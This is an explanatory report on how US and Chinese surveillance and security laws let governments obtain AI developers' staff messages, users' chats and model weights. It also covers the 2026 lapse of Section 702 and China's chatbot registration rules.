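A *national security letter* is a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge. It can cover a subscriber's details and records of who contacted whom, but not what they wrote. Other versions go to banks and credit agencies, so the FBI could look for unexplained payments to an engineer without alerting her employer. A company that receives a letter can ask a court to review the letter or the ban on discussing it. According to ODNI, the FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025.

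In a criminal case, investigators who want messages normally get a warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. They must persuade a judge that the account probably contains evidence of a crime. The provider then copies the account from its own servers. Investigators can get less sensitive data more easily. They can get traffic records with a court order based on specific facts, and a name and payment details with a subpoena.

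The government can use these warrants against both Americans and foreigners. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI hardware and software. He had uploaded Google's files to his personal Google account, and investigators can get that kind of evidence with such a warrant.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce any data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is. This settled whether a warrant covers data that an American company stores abroad, a question raised when Microsoft refused to hand over emails from a server in Ireland. The act also lets foreign governments with an approved agreement send their own orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but China does not. The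 act gives US prosecutors little practical help with messages on a Chinese company's servers in Hangzhou, because a court would first need jurisdiction over that company.

Sometimes a provider has data it can't unlock. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets a judge order a company to help carry out a warrant. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled. The Court noted that the suspects were using the company's lines, the work was easy, and the FBI could not manage without the company's help.

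The FBI's dispute with Apple went much further. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered the company to write software for guessing the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that no court could make it build a tool to defeat its own security. The FBI dropped its demand the next month, after an outside party opened the phone. No higher court ruled, so neither this order nor the New York judge's refusal binds other courts.

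An AI developer could face either kind of demand. An order to keep a suspect's chats instead of deleting them would be like the telephone case. An order to build a version of the chatbot that coaxes a suspect into confessing would be more like the Apple case, and would raise the same objections as an order to retrain a model for the military.

### Data for sale

Agencies can also buy data. The Stored Communications Act bars communications providers from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, except in cases such as a life-threatening emergency. But many phone apps collect location data that the act doesn't cover and sell it to brokers, who can sell it to anyone. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic, but not the content of that traffic.

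With enough purchased location records, an analyst could pick out the phones that spend every working day at an AI developer's office, work out who owns them from where they are overnight, and see when several of them visit the same data centre. The House passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate never took it up. More than two dozen civil liberties groups asked Congress again in November 2026 to close this loophole, arguing that AI had made bought data cheaper to analyse, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

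### Three engineers

Suppose the FBI suspects that someone is passing training secrets from an AI company in San Francisco to a laboratory in Hangzhou. It is interested in an American engineer at the company, a colleague of hers who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and an engineer at the laboratory who uses an American email service.

| Route | American in San Francisco | Colleague on a visa | Engineer in Hangzhou |
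|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Not as a target | Not while he is in the country | Yes |
| Individual FISA order | Yes, on strict proof | Yes, on easier proof | Yes, if he is an agent of a foreign power |
| Executive Order 12333 | Not as a target while at home | Not as a target while in the country | Yes |
| National security letter | Yes | Yes | Yes, for records held by US companies |
| Criminal warrant | Yes | Yes | Yes, for his US email account |
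| Purchased data | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a broker has any |

The Hangzhou engineer is the easiest to reach. An analyst can make him a Section 702 target if he is likely to have information on an approved subject, even if nobody suspects him of a crime. The email company must then hand over his messages.

The colleague has much more protection while he is in California. Officials would need a warrant or an individual FISA order to read his mail, but they could get that order more easily against him than against the American, because a foreigner can count as an agent of a foreign power under FISA just by working for one. An American usually counts as an agent only after knowingly taking part in something like secret intelligence gathering that may break the law.

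If the colleague flies to Shanghai to see his parents, he could be targeted under Section 702 until he returns, because he is a foreigner abroad. The 2024 law also lets officials search Section 702 data when they vet any foreigner travelling to the United States, so they could find his old emails to a target when he renews his visa. Most of these disadvantages would end if he became a permanent resident.

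Section 702 can still expose some of the American's email. If she writes to the Hangzhou engineer, the email company will hand over her half of the exchange along with his. The FBI receives unfiltered data only on targets relevant to an open, full national security investigation, and the engineer could well be one. An agent could then search the data for her name or email address. The agent would need to write down the reasons and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, but not from a judge. The agent would need a court order to read the rest of her mail.

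The same rule protects her employer to some extent. An American AI company is a US person, so an FBI agent who searches the data for the company's name needs the same approval. Such a search might help the company, for example by showing whether Chinese hackers have been discussing its network.

### Messages, chats and weights

An AI company's staff messages are the easiest data to get, because most of these laws deal with communications. A developer often keeps its email with a large cloud company. Since 2017, Justice Department guidance has been that prosecutors should ask a business for its own data before going to its cloud provider, unless that would endanger the investigation. Prosecutors who suspect the developer's management will probably go to the provider.

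Investigators can also obtain users' chats. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's data on a ChatGPT user. An undercover agent was investigating the administrator of a child abuse website, who had mentioned some of his ChatGPT prompts. The agent did not know his name, so the warrant required OpenAI to find the account from the prompts. Investigators could use the same method to identify a leaker who had pasted a developer's confidential code into a rival's chatbot.

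OpenAI reported that in the second half of 2024, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, it gave governments data on only 132 accounts in response to 71 requests. These figures are a poor guide to intelligence work, because companies may report secret orders and national security letters only in broad bands, such as 0 to 249. The public also does not know whether any developer has received a Section 702 directive for chats.

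Chats with an AI model may be harder to protect than messages between people. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so a messaging company has no readable messages to hand over. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the example of Signal, which answered a criminal subpoena in October with only the times when a user created an account and last connected. But the recipient of a chat is the developer's own model, which has to process the prompt in readable form. Deleting chats quickly helps more, but a court can block it. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case made OpenAI keep, for about four months, ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

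None of these routes is well suited to obtaining an American developer's weights. The weights are the company's own property, not a customer's message, and the company can't be a Section 702 target. Investigators could seize a copy with an ordinary search warrant if the weights were evidence of a crime, but the warrant would not entitle the military or the NSA to run the model.

A Chinese laboratory's weights could be more exposed if the laboratory stored them on servers rented from an American company. The laboratory would be a foreign customer abroad, and the cloud company would be a provider that must obey directives. On a plain reading of Section 702, the agencies could ask for the contents of the account, including the weights. No such case is publicly known. The agencies could also ask for a stolen American model if a spy stored it in a US cloud account under a foreign name.

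### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and normally requires a warrant based on probable cause. It protects the American engineer and almost certainly her colleague, because he lives in the United States. It gives the engineer in Hangzhou little protection, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad.

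For decades, people in the United States also had little constitutional protection for information they gave to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court voted five to four to limit that rule. It held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of location records from a phone company, because the records reveal so much about someone's life and people can hardly avoid creating them. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on *Carpenter* to stop Baltimore's police from tracking residents with aerial photographs.

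A person's conversations with a chatbot can reveal at least as much as his movements. A federal appeals court had already held in 2010 that the government needs a warrant to read emails stored with a provider, and chats seem close enough to emails for the same rule to apply. But in February 2026 a federal judge in New York held that lawyer-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose them to the authorities. Prosecutors could argue that such a policy also weakens a user's claim to privacy under the Fourth Amendment, although the legal test there is different.

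*Carpenter* leaves two large gaps. The Court said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security. The case also involved records that police had forced a company to produce, so agencies can argue that buying the same records on the open market is not a search.

Judges disagree about whether the FBI needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. *Section 702*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that it doesn't, because the government already holds the data lawfully. It notes that the surveillance court has ruled four times that no warrant is needed. But in 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that each search must itself be reasonable. The trial judge who then took up the case ruled in early 2025 that such searches normally need a warrant, though she let prosecutors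 use the evidence because agents had acted in good faith.

The trial judge's view is more convincing for a search aimed at a particular American. The government lawfully collected the American engineer's messages because of the person she wrote to, but nobody has shown a court any reason to suspect her. Officials reply that they usually make these searches early in an investigation, before they could show probable cause. That is a real drawback, but an exception for emergencies and for victims of hacking would reduce it.

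Few people can raise this argument in court. Someone who suspects surveillance but can't prove it usually has no standing to sue. The government must tell criminal defendants when it plans to use FISA evidence against them, but ODNI reports that none of the notices given from 2023 to 2025 involved Section 702. A company can contest a directive before the surveillance court. Yahoo did so in 2007 under an earlier law, but officials threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and it lost.

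### Collection after the law expired

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. On 5 June 2026 the Senate blocked an extension by 52 votes to 47, with seven Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Many of the Republicans wanted to require warrants for searches about Americans. Democrats also objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. The House then rejected a short extension by 218 to 198, and the law lapsed on 12 June (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

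Collection continued because existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). In March, the surveillance court had approved another year of collection, so providers must keep complying until 17 March 2027. They also keep their protection from lawsuits, which some members of Congress had feared they would lose.

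Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Roll Call that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. Nobody has under the 2008 law, but in Yahoo's case the surveillance court held that directives issued under the earlier law remained in force after that law expired. A company that refused to comply now would probably lose too. Director of National Intelligence Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies stopped cooperating.

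Much more would change in March, when officials would generally need an individual FISA order for each target whose messages they wanted from an American company. Those orders covered 606 targets last year, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. To get one for the Hangzhou engineer, officials would have to show that he was probably an agent of a foreign power, which could be hard if he simply worked for a private laboratory. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could expand what agencies collect for themselves abroad, but it would be a weak basis for compelling an email company to help.

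### The ruling that nobody has published

The FBI has a poor record with Section 702 data. In a 2022 opinion, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including some for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The bureau has since tightened its rules, and Congress wrote many of them into law. By the FBI's count, searches for US persons fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the surveillance court had found the bureau's searches more than 99 per cent compliant.

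A newer ruling casts doubt on those numbers. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) dates it to 17 March 2026. The government had 180 days to review it for release, but the 13 September deadline passed and the ruling is still secret. Press reports say the court criticised tools that let staff filter a broad set of results down to particular people, including Americans. The agencies did not log this filtering as a search, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*.

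If that is right, neither the yearly count nor the audits behind Patel's percentage would include the filtered results. The FBI could have followed its rules in 99 per cent of the searches it logged while reading many Americans' messages in ways it didn't log. Homeland Security Newswire accuses the government of a cover-up. Congress is voting on the programme without letting the public see the most recent ruling on it, and without that ruling outsiders can't tell how often agents used the filters this way or whether they have stopped.

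### The fight over renewal

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Those supporters include Himes and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, both Democrats. Himes, who expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to winning them (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

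Warner thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. The obvious candidate is the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, has openly described that plan, but the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposes it. Civil liberties groups object that members would get no separate vote on warrants and would have to accept the surveillance powers or vote down the whole defence budget. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* reports that the Attorney General, Clayton and the CIA director asked Congress to act by 9 December.

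As of 4 December, negotiators expected to publish the final defence bill within days, but it was unclear whether it would include Section 702, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The House planned to sit until 17 December and the Senate until the 18th. If they do nothing by then, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before collection has to stop.

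The version the House passed in April would extend the law to April 2029. It would require FBI lawyers, rather than supervisors, to approve searches about Americans, and add criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. A rival Senate bill would require a warrant for those searches and shorten the list of companies that must help, which could exempt some data centres. Neither bill would add protections for the Hangzhou engineer or the many foreigners who use American chatbots.

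## China's laws requiring companies to assist the state

At least six Chinese laws require companies to help the police or intelligence services, and none requires officials to go to a judge first. An American who types questions into a Chinese chatbot is within reach of these laws because a Chinese company holds her chats. Similarly, US surveillance law can reach the Hangzhou engineer because an American company holds his emails.

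### Six duties to help

| Law | Who may ask, and for what | Approval | Penalty for refusing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | State security, police and military intelligence, for support and cooperation | None specified for a request for help | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution | Complaint, with no set way to suspend a demand |
| Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025) | Police and state security, for technical help | None specified | Up to 500,000 yuan in the original law, unclear since the amendment | Ordinary challenge to a fine |
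| Data Security Law (2021) | Police and state security, for data | Strict internal approval, not described | Up to 500,000 yuan | Ordinary challenge to a fine |
| Counter-Espionage Law (2014, revised 2023) | State security, for documents, data and access to devices | Head of a city-level or higher state security office | Data Security Law fines for refusing data | Administrative review, then a court |
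| Counter-Terrorism Law (2015) | Police and state security, for technical interfaces and decryption | None specified | At least 200,000 yuan, plus up to 15 days' detention for managers in serious cases | Administrative review or a court |
| State Secrets Law (1988, revised 2024) | Police, state security and secrecy officials, for help in investigating leaks | None specified | Depends on the agency | Ordinary challenge to a fine |

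"State security" here means the Ministry of State Security and its local offices. A large AI company would hardly notice a fine of 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), but its managers would take the threat of detention seriously. A company can usually challenge a fine, but only after refusing the demand and being punished. It would then have to argue against the security services before judges who answer to the Communist Party.

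The Cybersecurity Law applies to every network operator, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. An AI developer with a public chatbot clearly qualifies. Sacks (2020) points out in *Data Security and U.S.-China Tech Entanglement* that the law doesn't define the "technical support" these companies must provide, which may or may not include their encryption keys.

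Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They promised state support for AI research, training data and computing power, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025), and did not change the duty to help investigators. They also raised the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure from one million yuan to ten million, according to Fang's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*. The penalty a company now risks by refusing to help is less clear. The 2016 version listed refusal as an offence, but it is missing from the penalties in a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). If legislators did remove the offence, officials could still use the other laws.

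The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's permission. A Chinese developer might therefore break Chinese law by obeying an American warrant.

Since 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law has defined espionage to include illegally passing on documents or data related to national security and interests, even if they aren't state secrets. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, notes that the law doesn't define those interests. Officers investigating espionage can inspect a company's electronic devices and copy its data. They may take only what is necessary for the investigation, but an official from their own agency decides what is necessary. *Law as Leverage* (2025) describes judicial oversight of such searches as minimal. Chinese security legislation typically sets broad objectives and leaves much to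 officials' discretion, as Backer (2023) explains.

The State Secrets Law is mainly meant to prevent leaks. The 2024 revision added "work secrets", which are not formally classified but could cause harm if leaked. A developer with government customers might hold many work secrets. Carlsson thinks rules like these could make Chinese companies reluctant to hire foreigners.

In a war or similar emergency, the government could go much further under the National Defense Mobilization Law, which lets the legislature's standing committee put the whole economy on a war footing. An amended version of the law took effect in October 2026.

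### The dispute over article 7

The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) has caused the most alarm abroad, mainly because Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law. Article 7 also requires them to keep secret whatever they learn about that work.

Under article 14 of China's National Intelligence Law, intelligence agencies may "request relevant organs, organisations, and citizens provide necessary support, assistance, and cooperation", in the translation used by the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Other articles let officers enter restricted sites, question people, take files and commandeer vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human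 rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations.

Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, saw the law as a move from defence to offence. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) notes that the original Counter-Espionage Law required companies to help prevent spying against China, while the new law required them to help China gather intelligence. He found no provision that let anyone refuse, and no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it. The law also leaves "intelligence" undefined and relies on Xi Jinping's idea of comprehensive national security, which can cover almost any economic, technological or cultural matter.

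Article 7 of China's intelligence law mentions neither data nor theft, but some sources have made stronger claims about it. Jamestown Foundation (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that it prohibits companies from withholding data from intelligence agencies. The Cipher Brief opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) treats article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets.

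Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who founded the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that it is far from clear that article 7 was meant to make people gather or share information. The law punishes people for obstructing intelligence work but not for failing to help with it. The phrase "in accordance with law" may also make that help subject to limits in other statutes, such as China's privacy law. Daum thought article 11 was the best guide to what the law means by intelligence work. It tells the agencies to collect information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China, so that the state can prevent, stop or punish it, which sounds more like counterintelligence than espionage.

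Daum thought that the government could spy without article 7, and that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from a security agency however the statute was worded. He therefore did not conclude that data is safe in China.

The drafting history is inconclusive. A May 2017 draft listed companies among those who had to help, while the final version refers to organisations and citizens. Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the text and Carlsson thinks they chose the word "organisations" to cover every kind, but an AI lab is an organisation on either view.

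Daum's reading fits the text better than the claim that every Chinese company has a standing duty to spy, but it relies on limits that a company can't easily enforce. If an agency decides that article 11 covers a request, the company can complain, possibly only to the agency itself, and has no clear way to get a judge to overrule the decision. Carlsson thinks the law confirms an existing practice based on the party-state's power and on custom. If she is right, repealing article 7 would change little.

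### A request for weights and chats

Suppose the Ministry of State Security asks a private AI lab in Hangzhou for the weights of an unreleased model and the chats of all its foreign users. (It wouldn't need to ask for the weights of most of DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes them.)

On Tanner's reading, the ministry could easily justify both requests. It could use the model to find software flaws or sort through intercepted messages, and search the chats for useful facts about foreigners. Both uses would support intelligence work in the broad sense, and the lab would have no recognised procedure for refusing.

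Daum's reading would give the lab's lawyers more grounds to object. Weights are not information about a foreign threat, so article 11 doesn't obviously cover them. The ministry could call them "necessary support" under article 14, but the lawyers could reply that article 8 protects a company's legitimate interests and that the unreleased model is the lab's most valuable property. The power to commandeer property would help the ministry only a little. It covers communications equipment and buildings, which the ministry must later return or restore, so it fits a demand to use the lab's data centre better than a demand to keep a copy of its model.

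A request for the chats of one foreigner suspected of spying would be lawful on almost any reading of the law, and the Counter-Espionage Law would provide a clearer basis for it. Requesting everyone's chats would be much harder to defend, because China's privacy law limits state bodies to the personal data they need for their legal duties. That law also protects foreigners when a company handles their data in China.

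The lab's managers would have to decide whether to make these arguments to an agency that might treat a refusal as obstruction. Tanner notes that the law doesn't define when a failure to cooperate becomes obstruction. The lab also needs the goodwill of other officials, for example to register its next model. It would probably hand over the suspected spy's chats at once and try to persuade the ministry to narrow its request for the rest. If the ministry insisted, the lab would probably give in.

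The two readings therefore differ mainly on how often the ministry would get foreigners' chats, rather than on whether it could. Companies might send foreigners' data routinely if they had a standing duty to supply anything useful, but if Daum is right, most chats will probably stay with the companies unless an official has a reason to want them.

Storing the chats outside China might not protect them from the Chinese state. Huawei's Chinese lawyers argued in 2018 that the National Intelligence Law did not reach the company's foreign subsidiaries. Carlsson thinks the law can cover a whole Chinese corporate group, so a parent company could tell its subsidiaries to cooperate. The parent could also appoint Chinese citizens to run the subsidiaries, because the law covers citizens wherever they live. In practice, it may matter more whether engineers in Hangzhou can log in to the foreign servers.

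### What regulators found about DeepSeek

DeepSeek tells users in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China, including their prompts, uploaded files, chat history and device details. The version in force when its chatbot became popular in January 2025 also listed the rhythm of users' typing. The company reserves the right to share data with the authorities to comply with the law. American developers have similar clauses, but they can fight a demand in an independent court.

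Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it kept the data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator rejected this answer and on 30 January 2025 ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending the prompts. The regulator recommended that DeepSeek have the prompts deleted.

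In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She said the company had not shown that Germans' data had the same protection in China as in the European Union, and pointed to the Chinese authorities' extensive rights to access data.

These regulators established that DeepSeek broke privacy rules or failed to show that it followed them. None of them published evidence that a Chinese intelligence agency had read a user's chats. Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found code on DeepSeek's login page that could connect to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, but saw no data going there in its tests. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus and willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations.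 The official gave no public evidence for the claim about users' data.

### How the police watch companies

Chinese officials can learn a lot about a developer without invoking the National Intelligence Law. Under the Cybersecurity Law, companies that let people publish information or exchange messages must check users' real identities. Chinese mobile numbers are registered to named people, so police who find a chat linked to a phone number can usually identify its author. Foreigners can often sign up with just an email address, which makes them harder to identify from their account alone.

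Network operators, including chatbot companies, must keep relevant logs for at least six months. If they find users spreading prohibited information, they must stop it, keep a record and report it, so they have to do some of the police's monitoring.

Police can also inspect internet companies. Rules issued by the Ministry of Public Security in 2018 let officers enter a company's offices and server rooms, copy relevant information and test its systems remotely for security flaws. Under the Cybersecurity Law, officials may use information they obtain while protecting networks only for that purpose. Officials who break this rule can be disciplined, but a company would have trouble finding out about a violation.

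The police also supervise a scheme that grades computer systems from one to five by how much harm a successful attack would cause. A system is level three if its failure could seriously harm public order or threaten national security, and a large AI service could well reach that level. According to Sacks, the company first assesses itself and then works with an outside auditor, typically one with links to the local police, who interviews staff, watches tests and sends the police a report. Systems at level three and above must have some form of security monitoring connected to the police. Sacks could not tell from the rules whether this meant a device on the network or merely a security guard. She found no written requirement to hand over all data or encryption keys.

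Some state monitoring happens inside companies. In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security announced that it would put police offices in major internet companies. Many private companies also have Communist Party committees, and public campaigns encourage citizens to report suspected spies. Companies must also report software flaws to the authorities. The US government's counter-intelligence centre warns that this could let the state exploit the flaws before the public knows about them (NCSC, 2023).

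The state can use these powers to learn much more about a developer's users and security than about its research. An inspector may see where a lab stores its model weights and who can access them, but a local police bureau may not have the expertise to work out from that how the lab trained the model.

### Why officials don't always get their way

Chinese companies often bargain when officials make demands. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a US Senate hearing in March 2020 that many Chinese companies say privately that they routinely resist requests for data. They avoid saying so publicly because attention makes officials insist. A few cases became known anyway. The ride-hailing company Didi at first refused to give data to police investigating the murder of passengers, and Tencent and Alibaba refused to give their transaction data to a credit reporting programme under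 the central bank.

Rivalry within the government can help companies resist demands for data. Data brings political power, and Sacks reports that the central bank and the state planning agency have a history of withholding it from each other. A company may ask friendly officials in one agency to stop another from demanding its data. Local officials also have to deliver economic growth, so they have little reason to drive away a successful employer with excessive security demands. An AI lab that brings prestige and investment to its city could expect some protection, although a city government probably has less influence over the Ministry of State Security than over its own police.

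Most of this evidence predates Beijing's campaign against large technology companies, which began in late 2020. That November, regulators halted a huge share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In 2021 Ant's consumer lending service said it would share credit data with the central bank, and in 2022 regulators fined Didi about eight billion yuan for breaking data laws. These companies were able to refuse until the leadership decided to press them. Sacks herself accepted that the government can get any data it really wants.

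China wants its AI models to succeed abroad, which gives it a reason to be careful with foreigners' data. Several countries kept Huawei out of their 5G networks partly because they suspected it would have to help Chinese intelligence. The Cipher Brief argues that the National Intelligence Law backfired by making foreign governments scrutinise Chinese citizens and companies more closely. In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of its chatbot becoming popular. Proof that a lab had handed over foreign customers' chats would make it much harder for Chinese models to succeed abroad, so the ministry has a reason to request such data rarely, and everyone involved has a reason to hide the requests.

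There is no publicly documented case of a Chinese intelligence agency forcing an AI lab to hand over its weights or foreign users' chats. The Cairo Review goes further, claiming there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a company that revealed one could be punished for leaking intelligence secrets.

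The best-documented demand of this sort came in April 2004, when the Beijing State Security Bureau sent a notice to the Chinese office of Yahoo, an American company, asking for the registration details, login records and emails of one account. The account belonged to Shi Tao, a journalist who had sent a foreign website a summary of the government's instructions on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Yahoo complied, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for leaking state secrets. The public learned of Yahoo's part because the court mentioned it in the verdict.

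## Licences, state shareholdings and travel limits in China

In ordinary times, Beijing steers AI companies through required approvals, small shareholdings, state money, and control over which people and technologies may leave the country. A company may never be contacted by the Ministry of State Security, but it needs the Cyberspace Administration's approval to offer a chatbot to the public.

### Registering a chatbot

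In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which XJTLU, a university in Suzhou, describes as China's first special legislation on the subject. The measures require providers to file any service that has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Almost any public chatbot fits that description.

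The company has to make two filings, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm filing goes to the central Cyberspace Administration and describes what the algorithm does and what the company uses it for. The generative AI filing goes to the provincial office and takes much more work. It includes a security assessment, the company's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

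A technical standard of February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, shows what the tests involve. It listed 31 risks, starting with content that undermines state power or "socialist core values", then discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The company had to write at least 2,000 questions covering these risks. When testers put 1,000 of them to the model, at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable.

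The company also needed 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 per cent of a sample from the second. The second set included questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

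Officials then test the model themselves. If they accept it, the service gets a filing number and can open to the public. Under Chinese law this is a filing, but it works like a licence. Baidu, the search company, showed its Ernie chatbot to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when officials granted the first approvals.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler local registration. The company must display the model's name and filing number, according to a Beijing notice reported by Zhitong Caijing (2025).

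The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025, plus 435 apps that had registered locally. Another 48 services and 46 apps followed in January and February 2026. Hundreds of companies have therefore got through the process, which suggests that it delays chatbots more than it prevents them.

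If a chatbot produces illegal content after its launch, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Officials can also inspect the company, which must then explain where its training data came from, how much it used, how it labelled the data and how the algorithm works. The Cyberspace Administration said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI.

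Chatbots that imitate a friend or partner now face extra rules. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) noted that the Cyberspace Administration was planning measures on "anthropomorphic" services. The agency's December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, bring in a human when someone talked of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. It would also have required a new security assessment once a service reached a million registered users. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling humanlike custom agents as the date approached.

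### What the checks leave out

The 2023 measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab can train a model and let its own engineers use it for months without registering anything. The measures don't cover most academic research either.

The tests also mainly cover what a chatbot writes. A model that gave approved answers about Chinese history might pass even if it were very good at breaking into foreign networks. By contrast, the American testing scheme of June 2026 checks for strong hacking abilities but not political content.

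The government kept the measures fairly light. A draft in April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody could do for text collected from across the internet. The final version calls for effective steps to improve the data. China's developers were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and the draft could have stopped them from releasing much.

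### One per cent of a company

The state also buys shares in private companies. A *golden share* is a small stake, usually about 1 per cent, that comes with special rights such as a seat on the board. The Communist Party endorsed the idea for media companies in 2013, and the Cyberspace Administration later set up a fund that buys such stakes.

In April 2021 a company owned by that fund and two other state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which held licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, who had worked at the Cyberspace Administration. ByteDance says that Chinese rules on news and information services required the arrangement, and that it does not affect business abroad.

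In January 2023 the fund took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media unit in Guangzhou. Company records then showed a new director with the same name as a Cyberspace Administration official. The unit was separate from Alibaba's cloud division, which develops the Qwen models.

A state-appointed director with one of three board seats can't outvote the other two directors, but he can see the company's plans before it acts on them, and his colleagues know which regulator he came from. These state shareholdings were in companies that publish news and video, so they are better evidence of control over content than of control over AI research.

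Party committees give officials another way to influence companies. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to provide for its activities. In a private company, the committee usually has no formal vote on business decisions and gets its influence from its members' jobs. At ByteDance, for example, the editor-in-chief also led the party committee.

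A company's party committee can become more important when the company is in trouble. In April 2018 regulators permanently closed ByteDance's popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi, for vulgar content. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen party work and raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

### State money and computing power

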